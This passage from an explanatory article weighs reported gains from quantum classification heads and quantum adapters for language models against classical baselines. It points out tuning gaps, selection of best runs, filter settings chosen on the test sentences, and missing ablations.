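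Unlike in the Llama experiment, the quantum and classical versions here had the same training examples. The dataset had 512 labelled sentences, and the team used 15% of them to choose between models. All the quantum circuits ran in simulation.

| Head | Parameters | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector classifier | 296 | 89.56% |
| Logistic regression | 769 | 89.06% |
| Neural network without hidden layers | 1,538 | 91.05% |
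| Neural network with one hidden layer | 148,034 | 91.44% |
| Quantum head, 10 qubits | 353 | 90.21% |
| Quantum head, 14 qubits, two encoders | 886 | 92.70% |

The quantum head's 3.14-point lead is over the support vector classifier, an older method that separates the two classes using selected training examples. Its lead over the best neural network is 1.26 points. That network is far larger than the quantum head, so the result favours the quantum design on size. The test had more than 8,000 sentences, so the gap is also too large to be due to which sentences were included.

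But the classical scores depend heavily on how the researchers trained each model. Logistic regression and a neural network without hidden layers are mathematically equivalent here. Both add up the 768 numbers using trained weights and compare the result with a threshold. The network has twice as many parameters only because it calculates a separate score for each class. Yet their accuracies differ by two points, which is more than the quantum head's lead over the best network. A more thorough search for good classical training settings might eliminate that lead. The table also lists the highest score from many runs of each design, which tends to favor designs that had more runs.

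The team later ran a version of the head on a real quantum computer, an IonQ trapped-ion machine. *Measuring Accuracy and Energy-to-Solution of Quantum Fine-Tuning of Foundational AI Models* (Knitter, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.8% accuracy with 18 qubits, and 91.2% after filtering. The team chose the filter's settings using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so they describe 91.2% as an upper bound. For comparison, the support vector classifier scored 89.56% and logistic regression 89.06%.

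The hardware test covered only 250 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of 1.2 points is well within chance. The authors argue that a consistent lead from 14 to 18 qubits strengthens the result, but the lead is consistent only in the filtered scores. Without the filter, the quantum computer scored below the support vector classifier at every size except 18 qubits. The classical score of 89.56% also seems to come from a different set of sentences, because accuracy on 250 sentences can only change in steps of 0.4 points, and the same figure appears in the 2025 paper.

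The later paper leaves out the neural networks from the earlier one. The simplest network scored 91.05%, slightly above the unfiltered hardware result, and the best scored 91.44%, above the filtered result as well. The quantum head was also no longer especially small, because the team had replaced its simulated encoder with an ordinary layer that has nearly 14,000 parameters at 18 qubits.

Knitter and colleagues also argue that quantum hardware could save energy, with a break-even point at around 34 qubits. That estimate compares running a circuit on a quantum computer with simulating it exactly on a graphics chip, and does not cover a classical head that uses no circuit. A user looking for a lower-energy alternative would consider the simplest neural network, which needs only about 1,500 multiplications per sentence.

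The quantum result most comparable to Multiverse's is from Dong and colleagues, who also measured perplexity on WikiText. Their adapter works alongside the second half of each layer. It reduces the model's internal values to eight numbers, passes them through a simulated eight-qubit circuit, and expands the result again. On LLaMA 7B it reached a perplexity of 8.38, far below LoRA's 11.51, with about a quarter as many parameters. With simulated hardware errors it still reached 9.03. On Llama 3.2 1B, where the circuit had four qubits, its perplexity was only slightly lower than LoRA's, at 15.28 against 15.36.

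In the larger model, about 139,000 of the adapter's parameters in each layer belong to ordinary matrices that shrink, expand and combine the numbers. Each layer of the circuit adds only a few dozen parameters. The team varied the number of qubits and the design of the matrices, and found that six qubits worked better than eight. It did not report results for an adapter with the matrices but no circuit, so the classical parts could account for most or all of the gain.
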